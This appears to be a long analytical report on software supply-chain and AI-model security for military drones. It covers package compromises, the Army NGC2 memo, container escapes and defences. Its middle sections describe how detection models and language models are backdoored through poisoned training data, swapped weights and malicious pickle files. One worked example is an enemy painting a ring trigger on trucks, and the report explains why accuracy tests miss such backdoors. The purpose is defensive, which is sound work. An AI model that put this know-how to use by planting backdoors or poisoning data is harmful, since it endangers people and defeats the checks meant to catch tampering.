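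In May 2026, attackers corrupted a release of TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites, without first breaking into the developers' network. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that an outsider proposed a change to the project, and an automated process ran the outsider's code with more access than it should have had. That code left tampered files in a store that several processes shared. When the official release process later used those files, the attackers' code took a temporary credential and published 84 harmful package versions. These carried a worm that then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

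Both release runs that published harmful packages failed because one of the project's tests had detected a problem, but the failures did not prevent publication. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during a failed run could have shortened people's exposure by hours.

### From a compromised library to a drone

Suppose a drone's software has 500 components, and each has a 0.05 percent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of weapons. The chance that at least one component is compromised is then:

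1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500 ≈ 22 percent

With 100 components, the chance of an incident would be about 5 percent, so it is worth removing libraries that the drone doesn't need. The assumption that components are compromised independently is unrealistic, since ChainDrop infected hundreds of packages in a few hours. If compromises come in clusters, the same average rate produces more years without an incident and occasional years with many. The chance of an incident would then be lower than 22 percent, but an incident could be worse than the calculation suggests.

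Several things can stop a compromised component from compromising a weapon. The developers may never download the harmful version, or the build process may leave out the affected part because nothing uses it. The harmful code may need a different processor, or an internet connection that a drone in a jammed area doesn't have. An accidental flaw that does reach the weapon still needs some input to trigger it. A flaw in the video decoder might require a specially made video file, which an enemy can't easily supply to a drone that films its own video. A flaw in the code that handles radio messages is more dangerous because the enemy can also transmit radio messages.

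To continue with invented figures, suppose there is a one in four chance that the developers download the harmful version, a one in five chance that the affected part ends up on the drone, and a one in ten chance that it is of any use to an attacker there. Multiplying these chances by the 22 percent gives about 0.11 percent, or roughly one chance in 900 each year.

That figure applies to attacks that reach the fleet by accident. An enemy who has taken apart a captured drone may know which libraries it uses and choose one that handles radio messages or camera images. The last two chances could then be close to one. The enemy would still have to compromise the library and get the harmful version past the developers, but could spend years on it, as Jia Tan did.

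### The Army memo on Next Generation Command and Control

The most detailed public evidence from a military system concerns the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is a command system rather than a weapon. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril received a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

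In an internal memo on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, called it "very high risk". "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," Chiulli concluded. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, says the system hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, and the system kept no log of what users did.

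The memo doesn't show that anyone planted or exploited a flaw, and the 200 unassessed vulnerabilities may include many that an attacker couldn't reach. But without logs, the Army would have struggled to find out whether someone had used one. Chiulli blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

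Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That statement and the memo could both be true, because the published counts of flaws refer to outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities and reduce the risks. None of these replies includes the number of flaws that were real or the number that the companies had fixed.

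By August 2026, the Army was checking software much more systematically, according to *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, an article from the news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library of the same name. NGC2 by then had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that scanning continues afterwards. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of compromise. The isolation worked, but the officials didn't say what the investigators found, so it is unclear whether the tools had caught an attack.

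This account comes from the people responsible for the system. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that after a test in January and February 2026, the Army's evaluators still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future tests. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the Army nevertheless chose Anduril in June to lead work on the layer that supplies data to the applications. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

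A flaw in NGC2 could still affect what weapons do. Its applications support drone operations, and Anduril reported that soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions during an exercise with the system. False positions on a commander's screen could lead people to aim at the wrong place, even if the software in every weapon worked correctly.

### Drone inventories and foreign control

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, has developed a tool for making SBOMs and checking them for known flaws. When CNA tried the tool on drone software, it found the same vulnerable package in the development kits of two unrelated flight controllers. Buying drones from two companies may therefore not protect a fleet against a single flaw. However, this one example from an organisation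 presenting its own tool doesn't show how common such overlaps are or whether an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

Sugg writes that few drone makers produce software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software. The industry has many small companies with different practices and little money for this work, and regulators haven't required it.

A list of components also doesn't show who controls them. In 2025, researchers drew attention to easyjson, a library for handling data in the Go programming language. Its repository belongs to an account owned by VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive has been under US sanctions since 2022. Nobody found harmful code in it. Developers also use OpenCV for target recognition and drone guidance in Ukraine. An article in Just Security warns that a compromise of OpenCV, or a change in who runs the project,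 could affect every system built on it. The article doesn't report any tampering.

Russian control of easyjson could let Moscow pressure the people who publish it. This is a reason to review each new version, or to keep a checked copy and stop updating it, but it isn't evidence of an attack. Checks on nationality would also have missed most of the attacks described above. SolarWinds is a Texas company, and the maintainers of axios and keyv were victims themselves. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Just Security recommends examining who controls a component, but only for the most critical systems, since armed forces couldn't investigate every contributor to every library.

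### Which defences would work

No single defence works against all four kinds of problem.

| Defence | Accidental flaw | Planted flaw | Hijacked account | Corrupted build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Helps find affected products once the flaw is known | Same | Same | Same |
| Vulnerability scanning: automated checks for flaws or malware | Often catches known flaws | Rarely | Catches some known malware | Catches some known malware |
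| Pinned versions: using exact versions until someone approves a change | No, and may keep the flaw in use | Only if someone exposes it before the change | Often, if the developers wait before updating | Only if someone exposes it before the change |
| Reproducible builds: building twice and comparing the results | No | Only if the harmful code is missing from the public source | Only if the harmful code is missing from the public source | Yes, if the other builder is clean |
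| Build provenance: a signed record of how, where and from what source a program was built | No | No | Only if the attacker bypasses the normal release process | Rarely |
| Supplier self-declaration: a promise to follow secure practices | No | No | No | No |

A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software, is most useful after someone else has discovered a problem. If a maintainer announces that one version of a video library is unsafe, the fleet's owner can find out in minutes whether the drones contain it. Before the announcement, nothing in the SBOM would show that the version is unsafe. The backdoored releases of the XZ compression library, for example, would have been listed as genuine components because they were official releases.

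Scanners can compare components with a database of known flaws or look for suspicious patterns in code. They work best on accidental flaws, and even known malware can get past them. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, a worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four package releases. Better AI may improve scanning, but attackers can use it too. Just Security cites reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find and exploit flaws in hours instead of weeks. An enemy could use a similar model to search the libraries on a captured drone for flaws.

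Pinning works well when people discover an attack quickly. The harmful version of keyv was the newest on npm for about 100 minutes, so a team that waited three days before accepting new versions would have avoided it. In July 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, made a three-day wait the default for routine version updates in its updating tool. But three days would not have been enough to avoid the XZ attack, which took five weeks to expose, or the SolarWinds attack, which took about nine months. Waiting also delays fixes, which is why GitHub exempts security updates.

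GitHub has made other changes that target the methods behind these attacks. A new version of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default, which would remove ChainDrop's usual way of starting. Projects can also require a person to approve each release with a second login step. This might have stopped the attacker who took over the keyv maintainer's GitHub account, but projects have to turn it on.

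Reproducible builds are the best defense against an attack like SolarWinds. If two separate servers build the same source code and produce files with different hashes, something is wrong with at least one server, or the build isn't fully reproducible. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as build timestamps. The method doesn't help if the source code itself is malicious, because two uncompromised servers would both have built the attacker's version of keyv and produced files with the same hash.

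Build provenance has a similar limit. Likhith concludes that it proves which source code went into a build but can't prove that anyone authorised it. The clearest warning sign in the harmful versions of axios was that they lacked the provenance record that normal versions had. But the harmful versions of keyv had valid records, because the project's own release process had built them. Some projects also record whether a second person reviewed each change. Rejecting unreviewed changes would make a single stolen account less useful to an attacker, though a patient malicious contributor might fool the reviewer too.

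The TanStack packages had valid provenance records too. The project behind SLSA, a framework that sets levels of protection for builds, says the third level would have prevented this attack by stopping one build from affecting another and keeping signing credentials out of reach. This explanation fits how the attack worked, though the project has an interest in defending its framework. The project also acknowledges that the setting that let the outsider's code run is outside SLSA's scope.

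Supplier self-declarations are the weakest of these defences because they record what a company promises. SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith while the intruders were on its build server. US agencies used to need such a declaration before using certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a January 2026 memo from the White House budget director, withdrew that requirement and called the old process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, but they can decide whether to ask for declarations or write SBOMs into contracts. The memo applies to agencies in general and contains no specific rules for weapons.

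Dropping the compulsory declarations probably weakens security only a little. Software bills of materials (SBOMs) are more valuable, and a programme that doesn't ask for one may have to wait for its supplier to say whether the weapon contains a dangerous library. Paulus recommends that Germany's armed forces require a list of components and information about which known flaws an attacker could exploit in the product. With both, the reviewers of the Army's prototype might have sorted the 200 vulnerabilities in each application sooner.

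For the striped-truck update, the fleet's developers can avoid much of the risk by leaving the libraries unchanged. The update only needs new model weights, so all 500 components can stay as they were in the last tested version. Two servers can package the update separately, and a reviewer can confirm that only the weights have changed. New library versions can wait for a slower update, unless one fixes a flaw that the enemy could use. The weights need separate checks, because someone may have tampered with them before they reached the build server.

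## Can a weapon's AI model be tampered with before it is installed?

Someone could tamper with a weapon's AI model before it is installed, and a code review might not detect it, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Retraining the hypothetical fleet's perception model on striped trucks may change nearly every weight slightly, and no single weight represents "truck". A code scan covers the program that loads the weights, so it reveals little about how the model will label a picture.

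An attacker could poison the training data, which means adding or changing examples so that the model learns something false. Someone with access to the finished model could alter or replace its weights. A model file can also contain hidden code that runs as soon as a computer loads the file. None of these attacks is publicly known to have reached a weapon. People have found malicious model files on a civilian sharing site, but the evidence on poisoned data and altered weights comes almost entirely from experiments.

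### Backdoors and accuracy tests

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Unlike the backdoor in XZ, it doesn't let anyone log in. The idea goes back to BadNets, a 2017 paper in which researchers trained a model to mistake marked stop signs for speed-limit signs.

Suppose an enemy slips 300 doctored pictures into the fleet's training data. Each shows a truck with a white ring painted on its roof, but the labels omit that truck. The trained model still detects plain and striped trucks but misses any truck with a ring, so the enemy paints rings on its ammunition trucks. Different labels could instead make the model mistake a bus with a ring for a military truck.

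An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. The share of trucks that the model misses in the test is:

measured miss rate = (1 − f) × m + f × b

Here f is the share of test trucks that have the ring, m is the miss rate for ordinary trucks, and b is the miss rate for trucks with the ring. Suppose m is 5 percent and b is 98 percent. If no test picture contains the ring, f is zero and the measured rate is exactly 5 percent, the same as for a clean model. Even if two of 2,000 test trucks had the ring, the rate would rise only to about 5.1 percent. Adding more pictures doesn't help unless they contain the ring, and the testers don't know to look for it.

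*CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by the way ordinary objects in a scene relate to each other, rather than by a mark, and reports success rates above 95 percent. Testers who searched every vehicle for odd paint would not find this trigger.

### Experiments with physical triggers

Many experiments paste the trigger into an image file, which is much easier than getting a camera to see it outdoors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) used a real object, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that cost about $3.50. The researchers photographed volunteers wearing it and left the wearers unlabelled in 502 pictures, about 3 percent of the training data. They then filmed new scenes with other people in the shirt. In the 16 main test videos that showed the front of the shirt, three civilian detectors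 missed the wearer in 83 to 100 percent of frames. When the wearer walked away from the camera, hiding the bear, the detectors detected the wearer again.

One of these detectors scored 86.14 on the standard accuracy test with the backdoor and 86.19 without it, so the test did not reveal the backdoor. However, the cameras were never more than about ten metres from the wearer, and a drone usually has to recognise a truck from farther away.

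In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put stickers on the roofs of cars and filmed the moving cars from a drone 20 metres up. Digitally poisoning training pictures in the usual way did not produce effective attacks in these real scenes, but a method they adapted to detectors did. Their demonstration includes cars that the detector identified as motorcycles.

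Results also depend on how much of the training an attacker controls. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could change the training procedure as well as the data. They trained four detectors to overlook traffic signs marked with a small blue square. With the square in a fixed position, the detectors missed 93 to 98 percent of signs when the square was added digitally, but only 60 to 85 percent in images of real signs with a physical mark. They concluded that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector.

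In the T-shirt experiment, by contrast, 502 pictures were enough, probably because a whole shirt in real photographs is a stronger cue than a small pasted square. The type of detector also mattered. A fourth detector in that study, which first proposes areas of interest and then classifies them, resisted the poisoned pictures until the researchers also interfered with its training.

The test closest to a weapon comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) used 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The researchers poisoned part of the training data by adding a coloured patch to pictures and labelling everything in them as a military truck. When 20 percent of the data was poisoned, the attack worked at most 10 percent of the time. That rose to as much as 39 percent with 30 percent poisoned, and 52 percent with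 40 percent poisoned. At the 40 percent level, the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72, which a tester would notice. The detectors also misclassified many pictures without the patch, so the false labels may have done more damage than the patch. The dataset is small, most of its pictures were taken from the ground, and the patches were added digitally.

In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025), Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues tested a model that helps a civilian drone find its landing pad. They put a small chessboard pattern in 30 percent of the training pictures. The model classified 96.4 percent of clean test pictures correctly but only 73.3 percent of those with the pattern. The researchers used still pictures from a drone's camera and did not try the attack in flight.

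An enemy who can only slip a few pictures into the fleet's data would therefore have an uncertain chance of success. A contractor who trains the model, or an intruder on the training server, would have a much better chance. The fleet's owner should guard the training computers at least as carefully as the pictures.

### Would 250 poisoned examples be enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that surprisingly few poisoned documents can be enough to tamper with a language model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

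The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

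Souly and colleagues did not test any vision models, so the number 250 doesn't apply to a drone's detector. In TNO's experiment, 20 percent of the training data was fewer than 300 pictures, and the attack seldom worked. The more general finding, that extra clean data may not dilute the poison, could also hold for detectors, but Souly's study can't establish that. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

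### Swapped weights and unsafe files

An attacker who can reach the place where developers store a finished model can replace it without tampering with their training process. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals mainly with language models, warns of an adversary who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the genuine one. The attacker then has full control over training, the condition under which the detector experiments worked best. The swap is also fairly easy to catch if the developers record the model's hash as soon as training ends and keep it on a separate computer, because the new file's hash won't match the recorded one.

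Hidden code in a model file is a more familiar kind of attack. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it opens the file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that people have found numerous malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The site scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, but such lists are never complete. *DITTO* (2026) presents seven test files that all got past existing scanners and ran their hidden code, which only printed a harmless word.

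For the hypothetical fleet, the danger arises mostly on the developers' computers. Converting the model for the drone's processor would probably discard the hidden code, but by then the code would already have run on a developer's computer, where it could steal keys or change the weights of the next model.

Developers can avoid most of this with a file format that stores only numbers and their arrangement, such as safetensors, but the program that reads the file must also be secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in Keras and Skops, two widely available tools for building or saving models, that a malicious file could exploit during loading. It is therefore sensible to open any outside model first on an isolated computer that holds no keys. Neither precaution protects against a poisoned model, because a safe file format can still store weights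 that contain a backdoor.

### How well detection works

Defenders can look for poisoned pictures before training or for a backdoor in the model afterwards. TNO's method, AutoDetect, checks the pictures before training by rebuilding each one with a network trained on everyday scenes and flagging any with an area that the network rebuilds badly. Liezenga and colleagues measured the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military vehicle pictures and 0.97 on two civilian collections. Another method, PAD, scored 0.90 on the military pictures but only 0.63 on one of the civilian collections, where three methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than guessing.

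AutoDetect correctly classified 95 percent of the pictures in one civilian collection as clean or poisoned. If it were that accurate on both kinds in a set of 10,000 pictures, 300 of them poisoned, it would catch 285 poisoned pictures and wrongly flag 485 clean ones. Reviewers would have to examine 770 pictures instead of 10,000, and the 15 poisoned pictures it missed would probably be too few to plant a backdoor.

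A real attacker would be harder to catch. The researchers had set AutoDetect to look for patches of the size they used, and it barely detected much smaller ones. An attacker could also use a mark that looks more natural than a coloured square pasted onto a photograph, such as a white ring on a truck's roof.

The largest programme on finding backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models, if the defender has reference models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. The second works backwards from the model to find a trigger that changes its answers. It takes far more computing power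 but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Drone detectors are small by current standards, which should help the defender, but a method that worked on one kind of model often failed on another.

Testers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Dunnett and colleagues briefly retrained their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40 percent of marked signs. If the fleet's testers found a backdoor, it would be safer to discard the model and train another from an older, trusted version.

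### Signatures, records and comparisons

Signing a model stops anyone from swapping it afterward, but an official can unknowingly sign a model that is already poisoned. If the official first signs the model when the update is ready to send, the signature can't reveal a swap made on the storage server a week earlier.

Converting the model for the drone's processor usually changes its weights, so its hash no longer matches that of the signed original. A second server can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results. Training is much harder to check this way because two runs on the same pictures often produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering.

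Records of training data should give each picture's hash, source, date and labeller. They help developers find related pictures once someone discovers a poisoned one, though they can't show that a picture is poisoned. If a reviewer spots a truck with a ring and no label, the developers can pull every other picture from the same source and check which models were trained on them. Without records, they might have to distrust the whole collection.

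The developers can also run the old and new models on the same pictures and have people inspect every disagreement. This would quickly show if the striped-truck model had begun to report school buses. It would miss the ring for the same reason the accuracy test does, unless the comparison continues on video from actual missions. Then, once a truck with a ring drove past, the old model would report it and the new one wouldn't. But if both models started from the same backdoored base model, both could miss the truck, and the comparison would show no disagreement.

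### Can the enemy poison the pictures that drones send back?

The enemy can influence the fleet's next model without access to any computer, because drones film whatever the enemy puts in front of them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how an adversary can corrupt training data by putting a trigger on something that looks harmless and letting the victim's retraining process collect it.

The stripes painted on Russian trucks confuse a model that nobody has tampered with. But when developers retrain the model to recognise the stripes, its training data then includes images of markings that the enemy chose.

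Suppose the fleet's crews send back 3,000 pictures of striped trucks, and nothing else in the collection has stripes. The model might learn to recognize stripes instead of trucks, even if every label is correct and every signature is valid. The enemy could then paint stripes on empty sheds so that the fleet wastes drones on them, or a drone could target a striped civilian bus. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit one just like a planted backdoor.

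Decoys could also lead to false labels. Defense One (2025) describes a Chinese company that advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts. If labellers mistook one for a real radar vehicle, they would train the model to treat decoys as targets. The enemy could also post doctored photographs online for the crews to collect. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses poisoning an adversary's data so that its drones misidentify American equipment, but it presents this as a strategic option and does not report an actual operation.

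The enemy's main handicap is that the fleet's own people label the pictures. Planting a backdoor is harder, though not impossible, when the labels are correct. Doan and colleagues report that their method worked with correct labels, while Ma and colleagues note that developers could defeat an earlier attack of this kind by resizing each picture twice.

The developers can make poisoning harder by limiting how many pictures come from one place or one week, and by having two people label each picture separately. Checking some vehicles with an infrared camera would expose many cheap decoys. These measures take time, which is short when crews need the new model within days. A shared national collection like Ukraine's can let many companies share the work of checking, but a poisoned picture that passes the checks could then be used to train all of their models.

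The developers can quickly check the striped-truck update by digitally painting stripes on pictures of buses, sheds and shop awnings and seeing whether the new model classifies any of them as trucks. If it does, the stripes have become a trigger, whether or not the enemy intended it, and the model needs to be trained on more pictures of striped things that aren't trucks.

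## Do containers and interchangeable modules make a weapon harder to secure?

The striped-truck update replaces only one part of the drone's software. Armed forces want to build more of their software this way, as modules that developers can replace separately. Every module needs connections to others and may come from a different supplier, which gives an enemy more places to attack. Firm boundaries between modules can also stop an attack from spreading, but an ordinary container is a fairly weak boundary.

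### Why armed forces want modules

Dividing software into small modules makes updates smaller. If all the software on one drone in the hypothetical fleet took up two gigabytes, sending it over the one-megabit link would take almost four and a half hours, compared with less than seven minutes for the 50-megabyte model alone. Modules also let a customer replace one supplier's software without replacing the aircraft, so companies have to keep competing after the first sale.

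The US Air Force has organised its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme around this idea. In June 2026 it awarded six companies contracts for the mission software, separately from those for the aircraft. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive rounds, after which the service will choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force can license software from any of the six companies for six years, and it will pay the full fee only for software that meets operators' needs.

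All of them must comply with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes how A-GRA separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Each aircraft's flight autonomy software keeps it flying safely and depends closely on its design. Mission autonomy software determines how to carry out the operator's orders and passes commands to the flight software through a standard interface. If an operator orders a take-off, for example, the mission software sends a take-off command to the flight software.

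Estimates of the time this saves vary. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told the magazine that fitting its software to a new aircraft takes weeks. The project's page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says swaps between aircraft will take hours instead of months. Both could be right if the first fitting takes weeks and later swaps take hours.

Separating mission software from flight software protects the aircraft better than it protects people on the ground, because a compromised mission program could direct a safely flying aircraft to the wrong target. Open Arsenal also lists being able to send new behaviour to the whole fleet at once as an advantage, but a harmful module could spread just as fast.

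Northrop Grumman demonstrated a finer division of software on 15 April 2026, during a three-hour flight of its Talon IQ test aircraft from Mojave, California. A test pilot took the aircraft to altitude and handed control to Prism, Northrop's mission software. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the aircraft then switched to Accelint's software, Applied Intuition's, and back to Prism. The company's release, carried in EDR Magazine as *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), puts Applied Intuition before Accelint.

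Northrop says the software was switched at the "individual skill level". Prism kept making decisions and loaded a skill from each partner, in this case for combat air patrol (guarding an area of sky). If Prism checks each skill's requests, it could limit the damage from a bad skill, but a compromised Prism could misuse all of them. The flight showed that the parts work together, but neither account mentions an attempt to attack them.

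Interchangeable modules also multiply the combinations that somebody has to check. Six suppliers' programs and two types of aircraft make 12 combinations, even with only one version of each program. If three skills could each come from any of three suppliers, one aircraft could have any of 27 sets of modules. A flaw might appear in only one of those sets, when two modules interpret the same message differently.

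However, a second supplier is useful after an attack. If the Air Force discovered harmful code in one company's mission software, it could switch to another's and keep flying. With only one program, it would have to ground the fleet or accept the risk until the software was fixed.

### What an attacker gains at each layer of a container system

A-GRA standardises connections, and containers are one way to package the software on either side of them. Military drones have used containers for several years. In a 2022 demonstration, Lockheed Martin and the software company Red Hat used a platform designed to run containers to update a Stalker reconnaissance drone's target-recognition software in flight. GovConWire's *Lockheed, Red Hat to Back Military Missions With AI, Edge, Kubernetes Tech* (2022) reports that the updated drone then had to detect and classify a simulated military target.

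Suppose each drone in the hypothetical fleet runs five containers on one Linux computer, one each for perception, navigation, planning, the radio link and the weapon-release logic. An attacker could enter at several layers.

A container starts from an image, a file that holds the program and its libraries, including any flawed ones. Someone who alters the navigation module's image controls that module from the moment it starts. Isolation should prevent the navigation module from reading the perception module's files or changing its program, but it can't stop the navigation module from reporting false positions.

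Container images come from a registry, a server that stores and distributes them. If the drones accepted whatever it sent, an attacker who controlled the registry could replace one module on every drone or reinstall an old version with known flaws. Isolation would still confine a single bad module, but it would be useless if the attacker replaced all five, because no uncompromised module would be left to protect.

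A program called the runtime starts each container and sets its limits. The most common runtime on Linux is runc. In November 2025, its developers disclosed three flaws that could let a harmful container escape to the host, the computer it runs on. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that looks after much of the world's container software, rates the severity of each flaw at 7.3 out of 10. Runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed them. OODA Loop's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* noted that nobody had reported an attack using them at the time.

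An attacker needs a malicious image or unusual start-up settings to exploit these flaws, so CNCF considers the risk much lower for owners who run only a controlled set of checked images. A drone with five fixed images fits that description. The fleet's build server may be at greater risk, because it handles outside code and just building a malicious image could trigger the flaws.

Perception also needs a graphics processor to run its model quickly, and a container can't normally access one. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that access and runs with high privileges. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let an attacker escape the container and take full control of the host. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.0 and affected every version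 up to 1.17.7.

Owners who updated then had to update again a year later because of a second flaw, disclosed in July 2026. It affected versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rated its severity at 8.5 and recorded no exploitation at the time of publication. Giving only the perception container access to the graphics processor would reduce the danger, but the perception module also processes whatever the enemy puts in front of the camera.

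All five containers share the Linux kernel, so a flaw there can defeat the separation between them. Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017 and became public in spring 2026, let an ordinary program take full control of a computer. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) explains that containers and their host share a part of the kernel's memory that the flaw could corrupt, so an attacker in one container could affect the others. The attacker first needed some other way to run a program on the machine, which a compromised navigation module would provide.

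Copy Fail has a severity of 7.8, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. The Hacker News (2026) lists fixes in Linux versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. Microsoft advises cloud companies to treat a break-in to any container as a possible break-in to the whole host, and to replace the host quickly, which a crew can do while a drone is on the ground but not while it is in flight.

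Copy Fail was one of many such flaws. By July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) had nine entries for kernel flaws disclosed that year. All had fixes, and attackers were known to be exploiting two. Containers make it easy to replace a module but not the kernel beneath it. Replacing the kernel requires restarting the drone and testing every module again.

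Attackers can also use old flaws. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned in June that attackers were escaping from containers through a flaw that Linux's developers had fixed in 2022. In the hypothetical fleet, the 35 drones that never confirmed their update could stay vulnerable in the same way.

Orchestration software starts, stops and replaces containers and grants their permissions. Kubernetes is the best-known example, and the Stalker demonstration used a lightweight version. Someone who controls this software can start a new container with whatever permissions they choose, so they don't need to escape from an existing one. US agencies advise administrators to run containers with the fewest possible privileges, separate their networks and require strong authentication, according to ITPro's *NSA and CISA publish guidance on hardening Kubernetes*. A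 small drone with five fixed containers might start them from a short list instead of using an orchestrator.

There is no public report of an attack on a weapon, or any other military system, through the runc, NVIDIA or Copy Fail flaws. The published warnings concern cloud services and ordinary Linux computers. DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, lists 188 rules in its *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* (2025), but the guide covers defence information systems. Nobody has published how many weapons run containers or how quickly their owners install kernel fixes.

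### Messages between modules

An attacker who controls one module may not need to escape its container if the other modules trust every message they receive. The modules exchange messages over a bus, a shared channel that carries positions, target reports and commands. If each of the five modules can send messages to the other four, there are 20 one-way routes. The drone may need only eight of them, and the other 12 would be useful only to an attacker.

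Common robot software often leaves these routes open. The original Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools for connecting a robot's programs, had no built-in way to check who sent a message, so any program on the network could publish a false position or command. Its successor, ROS 2, can authenticate programs, encrypt their messages and restrict what each one may send or receive, but developers have to turn these protections on and may skip that step when they are in a hurry.

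Signatures are optional in the second version of MAVLink too. They rely on a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so each drone in a fleet needs its own key to prevent an enemy who captures one drone from getting the key to the others.

Authentication also verifies only who sent a message. A compromised navigation module still has its genuine key, so its messages pass the check. The bus therefore also needs to limit each sender to certain kinds of message. The navigation module could then report a position, but the bus would reject an order from it to arm the warhead, even with a valid signature.

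The receiving module must also handle badly formed messages safely, since a flaw in the code that reads them could let the sender take over the module. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimates that about 80 percent of publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities are related to such code. Modules add to this problem because each new interface needs more code to read messages.

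### Virtual machines and separation kernels

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. An attacker who used Copy Fail inside one would control that machine's kernel but would still have to break through the hypervisor, the program that divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. Running a separate operating system in each virtual machine takes extra memory and start-up time.

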